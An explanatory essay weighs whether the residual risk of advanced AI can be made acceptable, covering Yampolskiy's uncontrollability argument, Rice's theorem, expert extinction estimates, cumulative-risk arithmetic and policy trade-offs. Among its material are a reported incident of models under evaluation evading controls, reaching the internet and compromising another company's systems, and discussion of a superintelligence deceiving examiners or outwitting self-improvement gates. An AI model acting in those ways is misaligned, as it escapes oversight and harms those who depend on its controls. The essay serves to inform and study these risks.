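# Whether the remaining risk of advanced AI can be made acceptable, and how to weigh it against the benefits

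## What is meant by the risk that remains in advanced AI?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safety measures are in place. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and medical devices plan for it, since no precaution works every time. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, raises the same problem, but some researchers think a failure could end human life.

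Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (CRC Press, 2024) that the residual risk of advanced AI can never reach zero. According to the publisher's summary, Taylor & Francis's *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he concludes that people can never fully control such systems, which therefore "will always present certain level of risk", whatever benefit they bring. He says the AI community should "minimize such risk while maximizing potential benefit".

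Both sentences predate the book and appear almost word for word in the conclusions of Yampolskiy (2022), *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey of reasons to think that people cannot fully control a machine more intelligent than they are. The paper's introduction is stricter, saying that the best anyone can hope for is AI that is safer without being 100% safe, and that this is "not a sufficient level of safety in the domain of existential risk". Yet Yampolskiy ends by urging more safety research, because partial safety is "a lot better than doing nothing", and by asking that limited moratoriums and partial bans remain options. These positions conflict, since requiring certainty makes it sensible not to build the most advanced systems at all, while accepting partial safety means someone has to decide how safe is safe enough.

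### Three questions inside one claim

The claim and the goal involve three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the risk can be zero, which is a question of logic and the theory of computation. The second is whether developers can make the risk small and show that it is small, which is a question of engineering and testing. The third is whether a given risk is worth taking, which depends on the size of the benefit, what people value, and what happens to them if they decline the risk.

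Surgery illustrates the difference between eliminating a risk, showing that it is low, and deciding to accept it. No surgeon can promise that a patient under general anaesthetic will wake up, so the risk is never zero. Hospitals can still count the deaths over many thousands of operations and show that a routine procedure rarely kills. Whether to operate also depends on what the patient stands to gain. A patient has good reason to accept a 1% risk of death to treat a disease that kills half its sufferers within a year, but not to get a straighter nose.

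Yampolskiy's impossibility argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the risk cannot be zero. He allows that the outcome might be a "probabilistically safe" system. Surgery is also only probabilistically safe, but surgeons can estimate its risk from records of past operations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review covering the most capable general-purpose models, points out that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Even a developer that had made this risk very small would therefore have trouble proving it.

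### The basic terms

Standards bodies define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That definition suits weighing risk against benefit because it does not count benefits as part of risk. The figures below are invented for illustration.

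| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability of a harm, taken together with its severity | Each year a factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that kills 10 people |
| Expected value | The sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability | The factory causes 0.01 expected deaths a year (10 ÷ 1,000) |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all chosen safety measures are in place | New valves cut the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, and that is the residual risk |
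| Acceptable risk | A risk that a stated decision-maker, by a stated criterion, judges fit to take without further reduction | The regulator's limit is 1 in 5,000 a year, so the factory may run as it is |
| Tolerable risk | A risk that people bear for the sake of a benefit, on condition that they keep it under review and reduce it where practicable | An older factory at 1 in 2,000 may run because the town needs its product, provided that the owner keeps making practicable improvements |
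| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects | A 2% chance of extinction and a separate 3% chance of permanent subjection make 5% |
| One-off risk | A risk that people run once | A superintelligent system has a 10% chance of causing disaster at its launch and none afterwards |
| Continuing risk | A risk that people run again in every period for as long as the system exists | A 1% chance every year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred |
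| Hazard rate | The chance per year that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet | Of 1,000 towns still unflooded in January, 10 flood during the year: a hazard rate of 1% |

A risk is acceptable only relative to a criterion that someone has set. In the standard procedure that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation first sets its criteria, then analyses the risk, then compares the two. A claim that the risk of AI is acceptable is therefore incomplete without a named decision-maker and criterion.

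The difference between one-off and continuing risk matters just as much for Yampolskiy's claim. His phrase "will always present" describes a continuing risk, and he adds that people would have to sustain control while the system goes on learning and changing. Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, he repeats the view that humanity will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that improves itself, which is closer to a one-off risk. A continuing risk can stay small in total, even if it never quite vanishes, provided that it shrinks fast enough. If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2%.

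An expected value calculated only from present deaths leaves out some of the harm of extinction. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 800 people. But extinction would leave no survivors to mourn, investigate and rebuild, as the smaller disaster would, and it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

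### What lies on each side of the scale

The harms at issue range from fraud to extinction. The first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, produced in January 2025 by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorted them into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks. ABC News' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* gives the examples of step-by-step help with biological or chemical weapons, systems that escape control by undermining human oversight or because people stop paying attention, and the loss of many jobs. Some malfunctions have already done damage. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation got round their controls, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

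Experts worry mainly about two ways very powerful AI could cause catastrophe on the largest scale. People could turn it into a weapon, or they could lose control of it. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of several dozen experts, considered both in October 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, the commission placed only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its top category, for threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100. It placed climate change and naturally occurring pandemics one level lower. The commission ranked threats by how bad the harm could be. An editorial in The Lancet called the likelihood of both dangers low.

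People weigh these risks chiefly against better medicine, longer lives and economic growth. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the same commission called AI's potential to advance health and wellbeing "enormous" and the risk of catastrophic harm "equally profound". Because growth compounds, an economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one that grows by 10% doubles in a little over seven. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, speaks of "radical abundance" if people manage the technology well, and of mass unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor if they do not. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, a Greek summary of an interview with him, reports that he granted humanity might have been better off without AI. The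 benefits are therefore as uncertain as the harms, and most of them, like most of the extinction risk, depend on systems that nobody has built yet.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the risk run from zero to near certainty, partly because the questions differ. A 2023 survey used four wordings to ask thousands of AI researchers about the risk, one of which referred to "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. The time span also varied, and AI Impacts treats a 5% chance within 100 years as at least a 5% chance over all time.

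Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a higher figure over a much shorter span. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values.) On 9 September 2026 he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The estimate is his own, not the company's, and he later said that the risk from today's models remains low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year, and 5% in a century would be about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's minimum would then be about twenty times the researchers' median, although the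 original percentages differ only by a factor of two. An even spread is not a realistic assumption, but the calculation shows why these percentages should be compared only alongside their time spans.

Asked about Hubinger's figure on the BBC the same day, Hinton said that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate". He thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. His more usual figure is 10% to 20%, though sources differ on what it measures. NDTV Profit describes it as the chance of catastrophic harm, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), describes it as the chance of human extinction within the coming decades.

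Low estimates come from equally prominent people. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at 0%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning, regards any number as a wild guess but considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios also lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Different time frames explain some of this disagreement, though not the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Huang's estimate covers about four years and Hubinger's 10% covers ten, so a person who expects the danger to come from systems of the 2030s could nearly accept both.

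All of these numbers are judgements, not measurements. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Huang makes a similar complaint about Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton largely concedes the point and calls his own figure a gut feeling. The researcher survey is open to the same objection, because similar answers to differently worded questions show that the opinions are stable, not that they are accurate.

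The objection about missing data applies to a confident 0% at least as much as to a tentative 10%, because an estimate of zero requires ruling out every route to disaster. Hinton adds that Huang has a large financial interest in selling more chips.

Hinton says that he uses a number only to convey that the danger is serious, not to make a prediction. He told the Guardian that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Most people would refuse to do so for an ordinary trip, but someone bleeding to death might accept if that car were the only way to reach a hospital. Even if everyone agreed on the 10% figure, they would still have to decide whether the benefit was worth the risk.

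## Must advanced AI always carry some risk?

Roman Yampolskiy considers lasting control of a superintelligent machine impossible, like perpetual motion. It would require what he calls a perpetual safety machine, which would have to run forever without one serious failure. If he is right, no set of safety measures can reduce the residual risk of advanced AI to zero.

### The case for permanent risk

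Yampolskiy's 2022 paper starts from the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is provably unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control a machine more intelligent than they are. He found only opinions, such as one researcher's estimate of an 80% chance of success and the view of Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, that the problem is "feasible but not easy". The pessimists he surveyed also had no proof of their view.

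Yampolskiy therefore tries to supply one by distinguishing four kinds of control, using the example of how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it drives on to a rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because it has calculated that exercise would do the passenger good. As the machine relies more on its own judgement, the passenger has less control over it, but a bad order can do less damage. He adds that even complete obedience is impossible, because a machine told to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does.

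Yampolskiy's paradox of the self-contradictory order doesn't show that advanced AI must always carry some risk, because a machine that fails to carry out one such order has not hurt anyone. The trade-off between obedience and judgement is a more serious difficulty, but Yampolskiy accepts that a system at a suitable midpoint between the two, with less capability than it could have had, might be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

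A theorem by the control theorists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby implies that a good regulator must contain a model of the thing it regulates, and Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a mind far beyond their own. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, including Yampolskiy's argument about a "perpetual safety machine". On his account, permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs, and to acquire none for a hundred years or more. Mathematical verification can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that rewrites itself is even harder to verify because it can store parts of its code outside the program that engineers checked.

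Even a well-checked system has to withstand attacks and accidents for as long as it runs. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system eventually fails. As evidence, it cites thieves who have picked locks, prisoners who have escaped from the most secure prisons, and hackers who have broken into networks of every kind. This is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem, and it gives no failure rate, so it is consistent with a vault that fails once in ten years or once in a million.

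Eventual failure is alarming because an existential failure would leave nobody to fix the problem, whereas an owner can change the locks after a burglary. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker therefore set the target for superintelligence at zero successful attacks, which they call unachievable. Yann LeCun rejects this reasoning. He expects developers to introduce powerful systems gradually and build countermeasures as problems appear, as they have with earlier technologies. Koçak and colleagues find that Yampolskiy and LeCun agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures.

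### Why no program can check every other program

The best mathematical support for Yampolskiy's view on verification is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what programs do, not features of their text such as the number of lines. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property. This means no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do something harmful.

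The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will finish or run forever. If a halting checker were right about every program and every input, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is "halts", Contrary loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the checker answers. The checker is wrong about Contrary, so no perfect halting checker can exist.

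A perfect safety checker would provide one. Let "unsafe" mean that a program at some point performs one forbidden action, such as opening a safe full of money. Choose any program M and any input w, and write a new program P with two instructions:

1. Run M on w in a sealed simulation that cannot touch the outside world.
2. When the simulation finishes, open the safe.

The program P opens the safe if the program M halts on input w, and never opens it otherwise. A safety checker that was right about every program would be right about P, and its answer would show whether M halts on w. Since M and w could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no safety checker can be right about every program.

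Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a concrete case. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an open problem, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. A short program could test the even numbers one by one and open the safe if it found a counterexample. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. He ran it for up to a million steps and it passed every test, as expected, but this does not establish whether the program is safe.

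### What the newer theorems add

Rice's theorem is more than seventy years old. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply it, or closely related results, to situations that resemble modern AI development, in which one program writes code, a second program decides whether the code may run, and the whole system keeps changing.

Pérez-Acle studies an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper has one list of rules for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and it needs finite evidence for every verdict. He shows that the list for permitting programs is harder to complete when the requirement is that a program must never open a particular safe. Anyone who watches a violating program for long enough will see it open the safe, so finite evidence can confirm every violation. But no amount of watching can show that a program will never open it, and no other kind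 of finite evidence can show this for every compliant program. If the requirement is instead that every customer must eventually get an answer, finite evidence cannot confirm all cases of compliance, nor can it confirm all violations.

A time limit makes checking possible but slow. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and see whether it opens the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than that, because a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Real computers are finite, so questions about them can be answered in principle, but the number of possible states makes this impractical. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. At 300 bits, enough to store about forty characters of text, that is more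 than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Self-improvement raises a similar difficulty. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that proposes updates to itself and an automated gate that accepts or rejects each one. Ideally, the gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, they construct an update that contains a description of its own code and runs the gate on that code. The update then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding random coin tosses to the gate does not help, because a deterministic gate could work through all the possible tosses and follow the majority. Hiding the gate's code makes the update harder to find, but it still exists. They checked their main theorems with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

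Their theorem assumes that the gate is fully automatic, that updated agents may run without limit, and that the gate must cope with every possible proposal. It does not cover a human reviewer, or a gate with a time limit and a fixed number of proposals, which can test them all and pick the best. The guarantee then covers only the measured score, and Moser and colleagues show how far that can differ from real performance. Imagine an agent that solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one more task but unable to solve another, and the gate accepts the update because the score rises. Without any attempt to cheat, five updates raise the score from 0 to 5 while reducing the number of tasks the agent can solve from 10 to 5.

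*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its successor will have the same safety status, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. It also argues that a second general AI cannot remove the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would itself need a supervisor.

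Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion about certificates is stronger than his proof supports. His theorem covers all programs, including those that were never safe, but a developer wants to know about a program that has already been certified safe. In his own example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification leaves it able to answer only one. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now can correctly predict that it will be unsafe after the change. For other modification rules the prediction is impossible, so the conclusion holds only for some rules. The theorem also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, so it would not apply if engineers could build an updating process that provably preserved safety. Gumbau Mezquita says that his result does not make self-modifying systems unsafe.

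*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claims and needs the strongest assumptions. It assumes that safety must hold for every possible input, and that society's tolerance for error must shrink towards zero as systems grow more capable. Developers would then eventually have to make systems almost perfectly safe, and Yao argues that the work of verifying this can exceed any realistic computing budget. Yao also argues that safe designs have "measure zero" among all possible designs, meaning that a random draw would almost surely miss them. But engineers do not pick designs at random, and members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find, as whole numbers are on the number line. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers can find a safe design. One of the three options Yao leaves open is to accept a risk that nobody can eliminate.

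### Does "no perfect checker" mean "always some risk"?

These theorems rule out a checker that works for every program, but a developer only needs to know whether one particular system is safe, and can design it to make that easy to determine. For example, a program that contains no instruction for opening the safe, and no means of obtaining one, will not open it. This one-line proof is compatible with Rice's theorem.

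The theorems also don't apply to a checker that can answer "unknown". Linux already has one, the eBPF verifier, which lets small extension programs run in the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle tested cautious methods of this kind on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language. They determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. Those programs are tiny, however. In larger models, his crudest safety test still admitted nothing forbidden, but the share of harmless cases it admitted fell from 72% to 47% as the models grew from three states to five.

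Another way around Rice's theorem is to check an AI agent's actions instead of its program. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes that an agent should only be able to request actions, such as sending an email, while a separate layer checks each request against a list of permissions (McCann works for a company that builds such systems). The layer never has to predict what the agent's program will do, so the theorem does not apply. But an agent with permission to send email can still send a persuasive lie, and the layer will enforce the list even if the list is bad.

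The theorems don't give probabilities either. They prove that some program will defeat any given checker, but that program could be one among trillions. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. He concludes that checkers rarely fail on ordinary programs but always fail on programs written to defeat them. This is less reassuring for AI than for most software, because a superintelligent system that wanted to deceive its examiners would write exactly those rare programs. A checker's success on random programs is therefore little evidence that it would catch such a system.

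Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research and one of its best-known pessimists, made the general objection years before these papers. Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design of mind, including those nobody has thought of yet, so one counterexample would refute it. People once called heavier-than-air flight impossible too. Yudkowsky also separates two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". He says that his own gloomy remarks about safe AI use the word only in the second sense.

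Yampolskiy says he is seeking a proof, the first sense, and he answers those who would settle for less than certainty: "With respect to potential existential impacts, there is no such thing as partial safety." This does not repair the proof, because it changes the question from whether the risk can be zero to whether a risk above zero is worth taking. Taken literally, it also treats a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction the same as a 50% chance, and people have good reason to care about the difference.

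Yampolskiy's conclusion is probably still right, for more ordinary reasons. A proof of safety describes a mathematical model of the machine, but the real machine has faulty chips and careless operators, and it meets situations its designers never imagined. A safe design also gives little protection against people who want a dangerous one. Even if an AI is provably safe, the proof can't stop somebody from removing its safeguards and distributing the result so widely that nobody can recall it, a scenario from one of the arguments Yampolskiy collects.

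Almost everything carries some risk that can't be eliminated, including a world without AI. Asteroids and volcanoes could also cause human extinction. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. People have always lived with that risk, and few worry about it. So the size of the risk from AI and whether it shrinks over time matter much more than the fact that it will never be exactly zero.

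### How small risks add up

The total risk over time depends on how the hazard rate changes. If the rate is constant at h per year, the probability of surviving for T years is exp(−hT). At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. If the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates takes the place of hT. Economists call this sum cumulative risk. If it equals X, the probability of survival is exp(−X). Surviving forever is possible only if X remains finite over an infinite number of years.

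Suppose the rate of disaster starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 20 years. The risk never reaches zero, but the rate summed over all time is only 0.001 × 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.029, so the chance that disaster ever strikes is about 2.8%. The table compares this path with some others.

| Path of the hazard rate | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
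| Constant at 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 0.1%, halves every 20 years | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Starts at 0.1%, halves every 170 years | 7.9% | 21% | 22% |
| Starts at 0.1%, falls to a half after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60 and so on | 3.5% | 7.6% | 100% |
| Constant at 1 in a million a year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

A falling rate does not always keep the total risk small. On the fourth path in the table, the yearly risk falls forever, but disaster is still certain in the end because the yearly risks add up to infinity. However, the total risk on that path does not reach 50% until about 20 million billion years have passed, more than a million times the present age of the universe. Over the next thousand years, a very low constant rate is better than a high one that falls. Yampolskiy's claim that every security system eventually fails is compatible with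 every row of the table that ends in 100%, from the most dangerous to the nearly harmless.

Risk also accumulates across systems. If ten independent systems each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. With a hundred systems, it is 63%. Keeping the total for ten systems at 1% would require each to have a risk of about 0.1%, so a risk that seems modest to one company can be far too high if nine competitors accept the same risk. However, if each new system carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk from an endless series starting at 1% would be only about 2%.

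The figure of 9.6% assumes that the systems fail independently, which is unlikely in practice. Ten copies of one model may share a flaw, in which case they could fail together or not at all, and the total risk would be close to 1%. Systems may also affect one another. Yampolskiy thinks that several superintelligent systems would be harder to make safe than one, while LeCun expects defensive systems to block the harmful ones.

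### Can the yearly risk keep falling?

The total risk will stay small only if the level of risk keeps falling for centuries, and anyone who expects that has to explain why it would. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit both suggested that humanity may be passing through a temporary period of danger, which Sagan called a "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad objects that supporters of this idea have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Technology seems to have increased the danger so far, through nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and it may be wishful thinking to hope that technology will soon start to reduce it.

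*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reports Thorstad's objection and tries to answer it with an economic model. In the model, new technology makes people richer and the world more dangerous, but people can give up some consumption to make it safer. They might pay for better detection of pandemics, for example, or ban a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is a constant multiplied by A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep. In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate, while halving the fraction consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that became twice as rich and spent all the extra wealth on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard rate.

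Whether a society would choose to give up consumption for safety depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When it equals 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, and when it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Staying alive to enjoy what one already has remains as valuable as ever, so a society becomes willing to give up more for safety as it grows richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a wise planner at first spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate climbs. Later the planner spends heavily and the rate falls towards zero. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

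The result depends on relative risk aversion. If it is above 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is exactly 1, the risk falls as slowly as in the fourth path in the table, and disaster is certain in the end. If it is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from the economic literature.

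With that value, growth of 2% a year and a hazard rate of 0.1% today, the risk peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, even though this version optimistically assumes that a single planner makes the best possible choices. The chance isn't much higher because the risk declines so slowly. Under the paper's formula, the rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years instead of every 20.

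Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer one withstands his criticism. The model shows that a time of perils could end for ordinary economic reasons, but not that people are living through one, because it assumes the two things most in doubt: that money can always buy enough safety, and that a planner with power over the whole world will spend it well. If no amount of spending can make a superintelligent system safer, β is effectively zero and the hopeful result no longer holds. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, raises a political difficulty. Governments may pay for dangerous technology because they fear conquest by a rival, and that fear can persist however rich their citizens become.

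*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the earlier version of the model to the case where AI takes the planner's place and runs the economy. The AI might correctly account for the risk of extinction. But if its values became fixed before anyone realised that growth raises that risk, it might underestimate the danger and take no precautions, and by then people might no longer be able to correct it.

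Stopping all technological progress would not solve the problem in this model, because existing dangers would remain and their risk would add up every year. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This finding applies to technology as a whole, and they warn that speeding up one dangerous technology without also speeding up the safeguards against it can turn a chance of survival into certain disaster.

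They also distinguish the danger of living with a technology from the danger of introducing it. The first can fall as society becomes richer and safer over the centuries, but those gains come too late to prevent a catastrophe on the day a superintelligent system starts to run. If that one-off risk is 10%, the total risk is at least 10%, however quickly the hazard rate falls afterwards.

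## Can risk be minimised and benefit maximised at the same time?

Yampolskiy's goal of minimising the risk of AI while maximising its benefits combines two aims that usually conflict. Both can be fully met only if the safest policy is also the most beneficial. Counting only the danger from AI itself, the safest policy is not to build it, but then nobody gets the benefits. In *On Controllability of AI*, an earlier version of his 2022 survey, Yampolskiy (2020) writes that the impact of AI, good and bad, is strongly correlated with its capability. If so, the systems that could help most could also do the most harm, and anyone pursuing the goal also needs a rule for how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

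### A choice among five policies

Suppose a government can choose among the five policies below. The numbers are invented. Risk is the chance that the policy leads to an existential catastrophe, and benefit is in points, with 100 for the most useful policy. The last three columns give benefit − (risk × L), where L is the loss from a catastrophe in the same points. Bold marks the best value in each column.

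| Policy | Risk | Benefit | Score if L = 1,000 | Score if L = 10,000 | Score if L = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Limited systems | 0.1% | 40 | 39 | **30** | −60 |
| Full systems after long testing | 1% | 90 | **80** | −10 | −910 |
| Fast release | 5% | 100 | 50 | −400 | −4,900 |
| Careless release | 2% | 80 | 60 | −120 | −1,920 |

The government can reject careless release without choosing a value for L, because long testing is both safer and more useful. Economists say that long testing dominates careless release. The government needs to know only which policy is safer and which is more useful, not by how much.

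The other four policies form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one goal without being worse on another. *SAHOO* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, weighing gains in capability against drift from the intended goals. Stricter or looser rules for stopping the cycles lead to different points on the frontier. Yampolskiy's goal is enough to reject careless release, but not to choose among the remaining four policies.

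### Putting a price on catastrophe

The scores in the table are weighted sums, where L is the weight given to a catastrophe. Fast release scores best if L is below 250, long testing from 250 to about 5,600, limited systems from there to 40,000, and not building above that. Two ministers who agree about every risk and benefit can therefore want opposite policies because they choose different values of L. Multiplying every risk by ten changes the scores in the same way as multiplying L by ten, so it can be hard to tell whether people disagree about the facts or about what matters.

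A weighted sum keeps decisions consistent. A government that uses the same weights everywhere will not spend heavily to remove a tiny risk while ignoring a larger one that would be cheap to fix. The method also never selects a dominated policy. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring and regulating AI, proves that minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always leads to a point on the Pareto frontier.

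A weighted sum can miss a sensible compromise, because a policy that no other policy dominates may still not win at any value of L. A sixth policy with a risk of 0.5% and a benefit of 55 would be an example. No other policy would dominate it, yet it would never win, because long testing beats it whenever L is below 7,000 and limited systems beat it whenever L is above 3,750. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe the right value of L for human extinction, and plausible values cover almost the whole table.

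### Setting a cap on risk

A government could instead set a maximum risk and choose the most beneficial policy that stays within it. With a cap of 0.5%, it would choose limited systems from the original policies whatever the value of L, or the sixth policy if that were available. Officials who could never agree on how much weight to give extinction might still agree on a cap, and companies would know in advance what they had to achieve.

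A cap still implies a trade-off between risk and benefit, because whoever rules out long testing in favour of limited systems acts as if L were at least 5,600. A cap also treats policies with nearly identical risks very differently. It would exclude a cure for cancer at a risk of 0.51% and admit a better video game at 0.49%. It also gives a company no reason to reduce risk below the limit. Some hazardous industries address this by also requiring any further reduction that is reasonably practicable.

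*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes a cap on the risk each American company may take. It suggests, as an example, an existential risk of less than 1% per month, as estimated by independent assessors with access to the company's systems. The group got this number by supposing that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months.

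The proposed cap is therefore an estimate of what one country could achieve alone, not of what anyone should find acceptable. The group calls it enormously high and contrasts it with the American limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It still prefers a cap on risk to a simple slowdown, because under a cap companies could gain by switching to safer but less efficient methods. But it expects companies to pressure the assessors, whose estimates would be subjective, and warns that a hostile government could use those estimates to punish a company it disliked.

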